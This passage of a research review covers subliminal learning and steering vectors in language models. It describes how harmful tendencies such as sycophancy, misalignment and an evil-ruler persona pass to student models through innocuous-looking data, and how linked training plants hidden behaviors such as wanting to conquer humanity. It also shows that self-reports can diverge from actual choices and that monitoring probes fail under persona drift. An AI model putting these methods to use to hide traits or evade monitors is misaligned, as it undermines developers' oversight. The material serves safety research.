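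- **A language.** The instruction told the teacher to answer only in a certain language, such as Spanish. All the selected examples were in English, but the student began answering in the other language.
- **A persona.** The instruction described an evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity. A language model then judged the student's answers. Asked how it would handle challenges to its authority as a ruler, one student proposed punishing dissent harshly and rewriting public narratives.

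The effects also appeared in students from other model families. This agrees with the log-linear model if different models have similar vectors ψ for the same response.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) repeated the method for sycophancy and misalignment. They used a much smaller teacher, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs for each tendency. They trained five students, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the teacher itself. Students trained on the selected pairs showed more of the intended tendency than both the original models and students trained on randomly chosen pairs. The random pairs served as a control because ordinary preference data could by itself make a model more sycophantic.

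Hu and colleagues also tried to recover the instruction from the selected data. They kept a model's weights fixed and used gradient descent to find a sequence of vectors that, in place of an instruction, made the model best fit the preferences. They then prompted the model to put those vectors into words, and searched for the wording that best fit the data. For the sycophancy data, one result included a promise to "only compliment you", followed by unrelated text about carbs. To score the results, one language model predicted five ways each recovered instruction might change behavior, and another checked whether any prediction matched the real tendency. For almost every student, at least one of three attempts scored highly. Instructions recovered from random pairs almost always scored near zero.

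The animal and language experiments give the clearest evidence that the selected examples teach something they don't openly contain, because researchers can check the examples for the word "elephant" or for Spanish. Sycophancy has no keyword to check for, and the preferred response in some selected pairs may be the more agreeable one, in which case the student could learn sycophancy directly from those pairs.

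### Gaps in the log-linear account

Part of the success of logit-linear selection doesn't depend on low rank. The method selects pairs on which the instruction strengthens the teacher's preference, so a student trained on them will come to share those preferences. The log-linear model is needed to explain why the change spreads to unrelated questions, such as one about budgeting. The Stanford slides end with the question of whether low rank is the real explanation. A stricter test would be to estimate the vectors φ and ψ before training, predict how much the probability of each response to new questions will change, and compare the predictions with the trained student.

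The mathematical guarantee is also limited. The theorem Shetty presents shows that, under the model's assumptions, the student's preference changes correlate with those the instruction would produce. It covers only the dataset's own pairs, and it guarantees that the correlation stays above some constant, which may be well below 1. Extending the result to new questions again requires the low-rank assumption.

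A low-rank approximation may reproduce most of the table but miss a particular tendency. It keeps the largest differences between rows, which mostly reflect what the texts are about, while caving to a hint might change only a few entries by a modest amount. Another limitation is that Golowich and colleagues measured low rank in logits, but the log-linear model concerns log-probabilities. These also include a nonlinear term, the logarithm of the sum in the softmax formula, which the log-linear model leaves out.

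The vectors describe only outputs, so they don't show how a model produces a tendency. Two networks with the same outputs have the same table, even if one uses a single direction in its middle layers and the other uses hundreds of neurons. A vector that works in output space is therefore not evidence that a steering vector for the same tendency exists in the activations.

The assumption that models share the vectors ψ also doesn't always hold. If it did, a trait passed on through number sequences should reach any student, but Anthropic found that such traits don't reliably pass between models with different base models. Even a shared base model isn't always enough. Hu and colleagues found that Llama-3 students learned almost nothing from number sequences that Llama-3 teachers had written, although the teacher's instruction could be recovered from the same data. The students did pick up the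 trait when the researchers trained only the vectors that represent input tokens. The log-linear model doesn't explain why the choice of weights to train should matter so much.

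## How fine-tuning can install a tendency as a vector

In 2025, Anthropic reported that a language model can pass a tendency to another model through unrelated text, an effect it named subliminal learning. A researcher tells one model, the teacher, that it loves owls, and asks it to continue lists of numbers such as "192, 437, 362". The researcher discards any reply that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student never receives the instruction, yet it often answers "owl" when asked for its favourite animal. Harmful tendencies can spread in the same way, through data that looks harmless.

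The log-linear model explains how thousands of slightly tilted examples could add up to a tendency, but not what happens to the student's activations. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) argues that the instruction acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that fine-tuning gives the student a similar vector.

### The teacher's vector and the student's vector

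Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B. They trained each student on 10,000 number sequences with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weight matrices and trains a low-rank matrix to add to each. The added matrices, called adapters, had rank 8.

Let x be a prompt that asks for numbers, and let h be the original model's activation just before it replies. The teacher's vector is

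v_teacher = average of [h(trait instruction + x) − h(neutral instruction + x)]

This is a difference of means that captures what the instruction adds. The student's vector captures what fine-tuning adds. It compares the student's activation, h′, with the original model's under the same neutral instruction:

v_student = average of [h′(neutral instruction + x) − h(neutral instruction + x)]

The cosine similarity between the two vectors rose steadily during training for every trait. It stayed at about 0.1 for students trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral instruction. All the vectors come from number prompts, so they could resemble one another for reasons unrelated to the trait. Blank and colleagues therefore subtracted the average over all traits. Each student's vector still matched its own teacher's, while mismatched pairs typically scored near 0.

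### Adding and removing the vectors

Adding the student's vector to the original model made it express the trait much more often, without any fine-tuning. To test whether the vector was also necessary, Blank and colleagues removed what fine-tuning had added along it. Instead of projecting the vector out, they replaced the student's component along it with the original model's:

h_new = h′ − (h′·u)u + (h·u)u

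where u is the student's vector scaled to length 1. If u is (1, 0), the student's activation is (5, 3) and the original model's is (2, 4), the result is (2, 3). This replacement removed over half of the trait-aligned behavior. The vector therefore explains much of the tendency, but in Qwen neither adding nor removing it accounted for the whole preference for cats.

They also intervened on the teacher, which had been instructed to love cats, as it wrote its numbers. When they removed the teacher's vector but kept the instruction, students trained on the numbers acquired almost none of the preference. When they replaced the instruction with steering along the vector, students did acquire it. In both tests, the intervention ended before the student's training began, so the vector could only affect the student through the numbers.

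The results also held for teachers that wrote code or paraphrased text, and for a teacher fine-tuned on 400 question-and-answer pairs to prefer cats. A student of that teacher named cats in 19.2% of its answers. Adding the student's vector to the original model reproduced 58% of the preference, and removing the vector from the student eliminated over 80% of it.

### Which preferences transfer, and to which models

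If students learn the teacher's vector, a preference should transfer only when that vector can produce it. Blank and colleagues tested this on 16 animals. They measured how often the original Qwen model named each animal when steered and how often a trained student named it, and found a correlation of 0.75 between the two. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, steering never worked, and the students didn't acquire the preference. The researchers conclude that an instruction doesn't transfer if a vector approximates it poorly.

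A later result weakens this conclusion. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) used the same Qwen model with rank-1 adapters and adjusted the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Preferences for rabbits and frogs then transferred strongly. So steering may predict which preferences transfer easily under one training recipe, rather than which can transfer at all.

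The vector account also suggests why transfer between model families is weak. Adding a cat vector would make any model talk more about cats, but it also has effects that depend on the particular network, such as slightly raising the probability of some number. Filtering removes the talk of cats and leaves the number patterns, which are connected to cats only in a model with nearly the same weights.

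Blank and colleagues trained students on numbers generated by a Qwen2.5-7B teacher biased toward cats. A student built on the same model named cats 67.7% of the time, up from 2.0%. In Qwen2.5 students of four other sizes, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. The researchers also found that a model's own vector helped it predict numbers from its own biased teacher, but OLMo's vector made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

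A tendency can still transfer to a model from another family. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama model on a million sequences generated by Qwen. The Llama model then named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. A Qwen student trained on the same data named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers.

Hu and colleagues note that traits pass between model families more easily when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. One reason may be that such answers still contain hints about the trait. Feng and colleagues examined filtered answers from a teacher that favoured Catholicism and found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in 200 of them. When the answers were filtered more strictly, students trained on them named Catholicism about half as often.

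### Random vectors and the choice of optimiser

Blank and colleagues also replaced the teacher's instruction with a range of steering vectors, including random ones. Every student got better at predicting its steered teacher's numbers, and its activations changed in a similar direction to the teacher's. But a student showed a recognizable trait only if steering with the teacher's vector produced one. A random vector changes which numbers the teacher writes, so a student can learn it even though it doesn't correspond to a trait such as a love of owls. A student can therefore acquire a vector that tests of its behavior don't reveal.

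The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can affect whether the student learns the vector. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. If one weight has a gradient of 100 and another 0.1, SGD moves the first a thousand times as far. Adam, the most common alternative, divides each step by the typical size of that weight's gradients, so it moves both weights by similar amounts.

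In Blank and colleagues' experiments, the gradients had a small but consistent component along the teacher's vector. A few adapter weights had much larger gradients that dominated the SGD updates, and students trained with SGD didn't acquire the preference. Students did acquire it when the researchers froze those weights and gave all the others the same scale.

This shows that unusually large gradients can hinder training, but not that an adaptive optimiser such as Adam is necessary. Feng and colleagues got plain SGD to work with a much higher learning rate and 100,000 different sequences. SGD failed when 10,000 sequences were repeated for the same number of steps, but Adam succeeded.

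### Steered and prompted teachers

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, compared students of steered teachers with students of prompted ones, using Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. To get a vector for cats, they recorded the activation after "Tell me about cats" and subtracted the average for 55 animals. They added the vector at one layer while the steered teacher wrote its numbers. They instructed the prompted teacher to love cats.

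The steered teacher's student developed a shift in its activations that closely resembled the cat vector, with a sharp peak at the layer where the researchers had steered the teacher. The prompted teacher's student showed no such peak, although its preference for cats was at least comparable to the other student's. Morgulis and Hewitt had already found that a steered teacher's vector reappears in the student at the layers where they had steered the teacher.

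This comparison doesn't contradict Blank and colleagues, because the two teams measured similarity to different vectors. "Tell me about cats" gives a vector for cats as a topic. Blank and colleagues' vector captures everything that an instruction to love cats changes while the model writes numbers. A prompted student could match that vector closely without matching the topic vector.

A second experiment is harder to reconcile with their account. Hadley and Gultepe froze the student's weights and trained only a steering vector at one layer so that the student would predict the teacher's numbers. The vector produced a stronger preference than LoRA when the data came from steered teachers, but no reliable preference when it came from prompted teachers, even though LoRA students of the prompted Llama teachers named the target animal almost 100% of the time. This result doesn't depend on how the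 cat vector is defined, and it suggests that a prompt changes activations in ways that a single vector at that layer can't reproduce.

The two papers therefore agree about steered teachers but partly conflict about prompted ones. The conflict could come from the models or from where the vector acts. Blank and colleagues found that adding the teacher's vector just before the reply, at every layer, closed 32% of the gap between how well Qwen predicts the numbers without the instruction and with it, so the vector reproduces only part of the instruction's effect. Running both teams' tests on the same model would help explain the conflict.

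According to both papers, the numbers have no hidden meaning that a reader could decode. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The change in preference became 1.9 times larger in Gemma and 1.3 times larger in Llama, whereas noise should have weakened the transfer if it relied on meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives. They caution that this doesn't prove that accidental connections are responsible in the unaltered models.

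### Why transfer needs so much data

Transfer usually takes tens of thousands of number sequences. Students can learn from the teacher's sampled tokens alone, which is puzzling. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* points out that transfer would be unsurprising if students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for every possible next token.

In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared training on full probabilities with training on sampled tokens. They steered the teacher with a known vector and trained only a vector in the student, so they could measure how well the student recovered the original. A few hundred sequences were enough to recover the vector almost perfectly from full probabilities, but recovery from sampled tokens was much less accurate even with tens of thousands. A few hundred sequences therefore contain enough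 contexts to identify the vector, and training on sampled tokens must need more data for another reason.

The explanation uses the Fisher matrix F, which measures how strongly a push in each direction changes the model's predictions. If the teacher's vector is v, the first training step points along Fv instead of v. As an invented example, suppose v is (1, 1) and F multiplies the first component by 1 and the second by 0.01, because the second has little effect on which numbers the model writes. The first step then points along (1, 0.01). Over many more steps, the first component reaches 1 and stops changing, while the second slowly rises to 1. In effect, training divides the second component by 0.01, which undoes the distortion from F.

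Sampling tokens adds random error, and training magnifies this error too. In the example, 100 sampled tokens would give the second component of the first step a typical error of 0.01, which is small compared with the whole step but as large as the component itself. After training has undone the distortion, the second component is 1 with a typical error of 1. With 10,000 tokens, this final error falls to 0.1.

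This theory predicts that training for too long on a small dataset makes recovery worse. With 500 sequences, the error in the recovered vector was lowest after 100 steps, and by 1,000 steps it was well above that of a student that had learned nothing. With 8,000 sequences, the error was lowest after 880 steps. The theory also predicts that new samples help even without new prompts, and taking more samples from the same 500 prompts worked as well as adding prompts. These students used plain SGD, which is further evidence that learning a vector doesn't require Adam. However, Chen and colleagues tested only steered teachers and students that learned a single vector. A LoRA student has many more trainable parameters and can also memorise individual sequences.

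### Adapter rank and full fine-tuning

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) found that transfer peaked at intermediate adapter ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared under full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found that prompted preferences did not transfer under full fine-tuning. Students of steered teachers still learned the vector, but less strongly and less consistently than with LoRA.

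Feng and colleagues traced the peak to the use of one learning rate for every rank, although low-rank adapters needed a higher rate in this setup. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and declined as rank increased. With 25,800 sequences, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3%. With 500,000 sequences, the fully fine-tuned student and students at every tested rank acquired the preference strongly. The reported absence of transfer under full fine-tuning was therefore largely due to too little data.

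*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also found that the effect declined little as rank increased in Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images as well as text. Training on 100,000 number sequences raised the log-probability of answers with the trait by 3.87 at rank 8 and 3.42 at rank 256. Fully fine-tuned students of a teacher that favored cats still generated cats more often than the original model did.

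Low ranks may help because a student can fit the data either by memorising sequences or by learning the shift they share. Adding sequences makes memorising harder but leaves the shift equally simple, so limiting the student's freedom should favour the shift. A rank-128 student trained on 10,000 sequences never named cats. With a penalty on large adapter weights, it named them 78% of the time, and its weight change shrank almost to rank one. Low-rank students also learned more than fully fine-tuned ones from data chosen by logit-linear selection. With steered teachers, however, rank made no difference between 1 and 256, and full fine-tuning worked with only 10,000 sequences. This fits Hadley and Gultepe's finding that steered teachers leave a simpler signal.

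Feng and colleagues split the learned change into independent directions to see how concentrated it was. At low ranks, the top one or two directions in each weight matrix produced nearly all of the transfer. One fully fine-tuned student named owls in 86% of its answers. With the top eight directions alone, it named owls in 19%, but this rose to 86% when those directions were scaled up to the size of the whole change.

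A rank-one change to a weight matrix adds a fixed direction to the layer's output, scaled by an amount that depends on the input, so the student may show the tendency only in certain contexts. Nief and colleagues found this kind of context dependence in Qwen students trained with a default system prompt that introduced the model as Qwen. With that prompt, a rank-32 student of a teacher that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers. With an empty system prompt, the rate was 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

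For cats and eagles, switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect. But copying the outputs of the student's early MLPs into the original model produced the preference even under a different system prompt, and it worked at many token positions. Blank and colleagues' student vector is an average over prompts with the same neutral instruction, so it describes the change in activations but can't show whether a particular word triggers it.

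More complex tendencies may need more than one direction. Feng and colleagues used a teacher trained to answer in French whenever a question contained a female name. This behavior transferred best at ranks 3 to 8 and not at all under full fine-tuning. Reproducing the teacher's full preference for French took about three directions from its weight change.

### When training one behavior brings out another

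Fine-tuning can also bring out a tendency that is absent from the new training data, if earlier training linked that tendency to something the new data does contain. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created such links on purpose by training models on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents about a fictional character with two unrelated behaviors. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers that showed only the first behavior.

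After both stages, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-OSS-20B also showed the second behavior, in 23% to 93% of responses depending on the character and model. Neither stage had this effect alone. The effect was fairly specific to the first behavior in the documents. For example, another character studies quantum mechanics in order to conquer humanity, and training Qwen to be interested in chemistry instead made it express that aim in only 10% of responses. Across all three characters, training Qwen on a substitute behavior produced the second behavior in at most 10% of responses, compared with 49% to 93% for training on the behavior in the documents.

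The links can also form chains. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Fine-tuning Qwen on the rubber-duck style then made it recommend whisky in 64% of responses, although no document mentioned both the style and whisky. Developers may therefore struggle to trace an unwanted behavior to its source.

Steering could replace the second stage. The researchers computed a difference of means for the first behavior and added it to the Qwen model trained on the documents. To check whether the vectors for the two behaviors simply overlapped, they repeated the test after projecting the second behavior's direction out of the first behavior's vector. The table shows how often the second behavior appeared at the best layer and strength:

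| First behavior | Second behavior | Steering | Steering without the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loving owls | Loving acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics | Wanting to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging friendships | 70% | 60% |

These are the highest rates from many settings, and the effect appeared only in limited ranges of layers and strengths. Still, removing the overlap made little difference, and the same kind of steering had no such effect on a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. Later layers may treat the first behavior as a sign of the character and then produce the second, though Hahm and colleagues leave the mechanism open. Training the model against the second behavior before the final fine-tuning reduced it to 0% for all three characters, but a developer would first have to know that the link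 existed.

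## Why a direction works on some inputs and fails on others

Most of the steering results so far are averages over many prompts. An average can hide prompts on which a vector does nothing, or has the opposite of its intended effect. Suppose a researcher adds the vector (2, 1) to make a model agree with users, and measures the logit of the agreeing answer minus the logit of the other answer. How much this difference responds to each number in the activation varies from prompt to prompt (the numbers are invented):

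| Prompt | Response to first number | Response to second number | Change from steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | +2.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | +2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

For prompt 2, the change is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. The vector did nothing on prompt 4 and made the model less agreeable on prompt 5, but it looks effective because the average change is 1.2. A vector that raised the difference by 1.2 on every prompt would have the same average but would be much better evidence that agreeing is a single direction.

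### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured this variation on 40 datasets. Most came from a collection of questions that a language model wrote about other models' personality and behavior. Each question has two possible answers, one of which shows the behavior. In a dataset on short-sightedness, for instance, the model chooses between $10 now and $100 in a week.

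For each dataset, the researchers computed a vector as the difference of means at the answer token. They added it to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line to the resulting logit differences. They call the slope of this line "steerability". A slope of 2 means raising the strength by 1 raises the logit difference by 2, and a negative slope means the vector has the opposite of the intended effect.

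The slopes varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the inputs. The inputs in the short-sightedness dataset fell into two clusters, which an average slope would have hidden.

Some of the variation came from the format of the answers. The researchers had balanced the training examples so that "A" and "B" labeled the answer showing the behavior equally often. Even so, many vectors worked better when that answer had one particular letter, and the favored letter changed from dataset to dataset. Contextual calibration wouldn't fix this, because it corrects the preference a model has before steering. In the table above, it would alter the starting logits but none of the changes that steering causes.

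The vectors usually still worked when the researchers added instructions to encourage or discourage the behavior, but less well on average, particularly in Qwen. Behaviors that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other. Vectors transferred best between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly, which is a problem for anyone who wants to steer a model toward something it rarely does.

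*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) reports that steering failed for many behaviors at every layer and strength tried.

### Two geometric predictors

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) examined activations to find out why steering works on some inputs and fails on others. They used 36 of the same datasets and Llama-2-7B-Chat, estimated each vector from 250 pairs of examples, and tested it on 500 other questions at strength 1. The vectors shifted the model's outputs the wrong way on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

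The wording of the training prompts is one possible reason a direction works on some inputs and fails on others, so one study compared seven kinds of prompt. A prompt could include the answer itself, an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, five worked examples, or any combination of these. All seven produced vectors that worked on average, and none was clearly best. Vectors for the same behavior often pointed in different directions when they came from different kinds of prompt, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. But if a behavior was hard to steer with one kind of prompt, it was usually hard to steer with the others.

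*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's longer account of this work, concludes that steering is unreliable mainly because of how the model represents the behavior, and that better training prompts are unlikely to fix it. But in its results, the success of different vectors on individual questions was much less closely related, and sometimes negatively correlated. Changing the prompts may change which questions backfire while leaving the number of backfires about the same.

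The first geometric predictor is how well the individual examples agree with their average. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two activations in pair i, so that the steering vector v is the average of these differences. Then

agreement = average of the cosine similarity between dᵢ and v

Here are two invented behaviors with two pairs each:

| Behavior | First difference | Second difference | Steering vector | Agreement |
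|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (2, 0) | 0.89 |
| Inconsistent | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | (1, 0) | 0.45 |

All four differences have the same length, about 2.24. For the inconsistent behavior, averaging cancels most of that length. In the real data, datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer backfires.

The second predictor is how cleanly the two groups of activations separate along the line between their means. Braun and colleagues rescaled this line so that the average activation without the behavior was at −1 and the average with it was at 1. The activations clustered tightly around these two points for behaviors that were easy to steer, while the groups overlapped heavily for the hardest ones. The statistic d′, introduced earlier, measures this separation, and higher values also went with larger effects and fewer backfires.

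Separation would help because the steering vector moves every activation by the same amount, which is 2 on this scale at strength 1. An activation at −1.2 lands at 0.8, among the examples that show the behavior. But if the groups are so spread out that some activations without the behavior start at −5 and others at 3, the same shift leaves the first at −3, still far short of those examples, and moves the second to 5, even further from the middle.

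Linear classifiers, also trained in the thesis on 1,000 activations per dataset, separated the two groups with little or no overlap even for behaviors that were hard to steer. This does not show that a better direction was available, because each activation has 4,096 numbers, and with that many a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups among 1,000 training examples.

### Why direction mattered more than length

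Adding one fixed vector could fail because different inputs need shifts of different sizes or in different directions. If only the sizes differed, the vector would shift some inputs too far and others not far enough, but always in the right direction.

Braun measured how much the lengths of the individual differences varied. In every dataset the lengths clustered around their average, and their relative spread was about the same for behaviors that were easy to steer and behaviors that were hard to steer. But the directions varied much more for the hard ones, so more cancelled out in the average. The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the easiest behaviors and more than four times as long for the hardest.

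These ratios are closely related to agreement. If all the differences in a dataset have the same length, the ratio is 1 divided by the agreement. In the table, for example, 2.24/1 is 1/0.45. Ratios of 2 and 4 would then correspond to agreements of 0.5 and 0.25, so even for the easiest behaviors, a typical example pointed well away from the average.

Part of the first predictor's success also follows automatically from cancellation, which shortens the steering vectors of inconsistent behaviors. Adding every vector at strength 1 therefore pushes those behaviors less. The link between agreement and backfires is more informative because, as long as the effect is roughly proportional to strength, a longer vector would make each backfire larger without changing which inputs backfire.

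The differences can also agree for a reason other than the behavior itself. When the training prompts included an instruction, the differences agreed so well that a vector from 10 pairs was nearly the same as one from 500 (a cosine similarity above 0.95 for most datasets). Yet these vectors steered no better than the other vectors. The differences probably agreed because the positive prompts all tell the model to show the behavior, which gives the differences a shared component for following that instruction. Comparing the agreement of two behaviors is therefore fair only if their prompts have the same format.

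All of these measurements come from multiple-choice questions and a single model from 2023. They are correlations, so they don't prove that inconsistent directions cause the backfires.

### The same trait under a different persona

Researchers usually estimate trait vectors while a model is acting as its default helpful assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026) estimated them again with the model prompted to play other characters. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness changed substantially with the persona, and the pattern of changes was consistent across traits and personas.

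The differences between the vectors corresponded to differences in steering effects and probe performance. To see why, suppose that the assistant's vector for a trait and another persona's vector have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding the assistant's vector then moves the model's activations only half as far along the persona's direction as adding the persona's own vector would. It also moves them 0.87 times the vector's length in a perpendicular direction, with unintended effects. A probe that uses the assistant's vector has a similar problem, because it measures the trait along the wrong direction for the other persona. The paper warns that monitoring may therefore become less reliable when it matters most, as the model moves away from the assistant persona.

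This can happen without a prompt to play a character, because a model can drift away from the assistant persona during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers a way to detect this drift. It computed a direction by subtracting the average activation over many played roles from the average for the default assistant. In the middle layer of each of three models, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first principal component of the roles' activations, so how closely a model is playing the assistant is one of the main ways its activations vary. A developer could use this axis to check whether a trait vector is being applied to activations far from those used to estimate it.

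Some directions carry over between personas. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* trained probes on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. The resulting vector still tracked the models' preferences when different prompts changed them. A vector estimated from the assistant also steered the choices of other personas, and adding it under an evil persona made the model more evil. The direction seems to represent how much the current persona favours something.

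### What a model reports and what it chooses

The same trait may also need different directions for different kinds of output. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song et al., 2026) tested whether a vector that makes a model describe itself as a risk-taker also makes it take risks. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B.

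The models played two games from psychology, one that involves turning over cards and one that involves pumping up a balloon. In both, going further can earn more but risks a loss. The models also answered a general personality test and a questionnaire about willingness to take risks. The researchers added the same vector at the same strength for the games and the questionnaires, which they ran in separate contexts so that answers in one couldn't influence the other.

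They compared nine ways of obtaining a vector, from four kinds of source:

| Source | Methods |
|---|---|
| Task instructions | A command, such as "Take maximum risks"; a stated intention to follow a gain-seeking strategy in the game |
| The model's own choices | A difference of means between game situations where the model leaned toward more or less risk; a probe trained on a similar ranking |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | Examples of risky conduct, such as speculative investing; a description of a thrill-seeker; the persona-vector method |
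| Personality profiles that never mention risk | A whole profile, such as outgoing and imaginative; the same profile built from five single-trait vectors |

To judge the effects, the researchers also added random directions. They expressed each vector's effect as a multiple of the typical spread among the random effects, and counted it only if it lay more than 3.5 such units from the random average, in the intended direction. The table shows the median effects:

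| Source | Effect on choices | Effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from descriptions and profiles passed the threshold in 31 of 40 questionnaire tests but in none of the 40 choice tests. Vectors from the model's own choices passed in all 16 choice tests, but their effect on questionnaires was weak and inconsistent. Raising the strength to as high as 8 did not increase the number of vector types that worked reliably on both. A persona vector for boldness can therefore change what a model writes about itself without changing how boldly it plays.

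Only the task instructions seemed to affect both. But a command like "Flip as many cards as possible" also mentions a large quantity, so its vector might just push the model towards large numbers. To check, Kocielnik and colleagues estimated 12 directions for such shortcuts, including quantities and response formats, and projected them out of the steering vectors. The instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on choices, and that effect no longer passed the threshold at any strength. The vectors from the model's own choices kept 74% of theirs.

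A vector estimated from one game also kept only 7% of its effect in the other, so it represents something about playing that game more than a general preference for risk.

The vectors that changed choices were nearly perpendicular to those that changed questionnaire answers. A combination of one vector of each kind moved choices and self-reports in the same direction in 91% of cases. When the researchers reversed the self-report vector in the combination, choices and self-reports moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Someone with access to a model's activations could therefore make its self-reports more cautious and its choices riskier. The researchers measured only single decisions, using the probabilities of the possible answers, and an agent working through many steps might behave differently.

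### Recovery during a response

When a model writes free text, a vector can work at first and then lose its effect. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them toward unrelated topics with directions from sparse autoencoders. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while steering it toward body positions. The model began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, although the researchers were still adding the vector.

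Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses and gave a better answer than its first attempt in 3.8%. The rate was below 1% in the other four models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters. No model started again in any of the 7,892 responses without steering. Vectors made from contrasting Wikipedia text gave a similar rate of 3.6% in Llama-3.3-70B, so the effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders. These figures count only explicit restarts, so they leave out responses that drifted back to the subject without one. The experiment also covered only two model families, so it can't show that model size caused the difference.

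Reading its own off-topic text can prompt the model to start again, even if it doesn't detect the vector. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy the beginning of an off-topic response, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. The steered model corrected itself in 2% to 3% of comparable cases, and only about half of those corrections succeeded, because the vector makes a good second attempt harder.

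The reason the model stays on topic afterwards is less clear. Text written after a correction had an average relevance score of 54.5, compared with 30.4 for steered text that continued a relevant passage of the same length and 8.7 for steered text without such a passage. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that having relevant text to continue explains about half of the improvement. Selection may explain some of the rest, because the comparison started from episodes in which the correction had already succeeded.

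Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track whenever it went off topic raised the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 14.8%. Recovery might be rarer for a tendency such as flattery, since a flattering answer can stay on topic and contain no obvious mistake to correct. Recovery also can't explain the backfires on multiple-choice questions, because the researchers measured only a single answer token.

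### Bad estimates and tendencies with several directions

When a vector fails, the tendency may still have a direction that a better estimate might capture. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes a direction that the standard persona-vector procedure could not extract from a model. The researchers recovered it by transferring a persona vector from a related fine-tuned version. The original model could respond to the direction, so the problem was the estimate. The estimate was also the problem for the risk-taking vectors that got most of their effect from quantity words.

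Too few examples probably did not cause the failures that Braun and colleagues studied. For most datasets, a vector computed from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500. Changing the kind of prompt did not help either. These results make it more plausible that no single direction represents the behavior well, though low agreement does not prove this.

In the invented example, the inconsistent behavior had differences of (1, 2) and (1, −2). The second number might reflect a detail of each question that doesn't affect the answer, in which case averaging has removed harmless noise and (1, 0) is the right vector for both questions. Alternatively, steering might require raising the second number for the first question and lowering it for the other, so no fixed vector could work for both. Agreement is 0.45 in both cases. If the vector often backfires, the second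 explanation is more likely, because a vector that had lost only harmless noise should still push every question the right way.

A more direct test would sort the questions into groups with similar differences, estimate a vector for each group, and try each vector on new questions of the same kind. If the separate vectors worked where the shared one failed, the behavior would need more than one direction. The persona experiments come close to this test, because estimating a vector for the same trait under each persona gave different vectors with different effects.

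The evidence is even stronger for risk-taking, because vectors from the models' own choices changed their choices in every test. The description vectors therefore can't have failed because choices are impossible to steer. "Risk-taking" covers at least two tendencies, what a model says about risk and what it does in a particular game, and each may have its own usable directions. Recovery partway through a response is a separate problem. The vector has already pushed the text off topic as intended, so a better estimate of the vector or another direction for the same topic wouldn't address the cause.

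## Whether a direction is unique and whether directions add up

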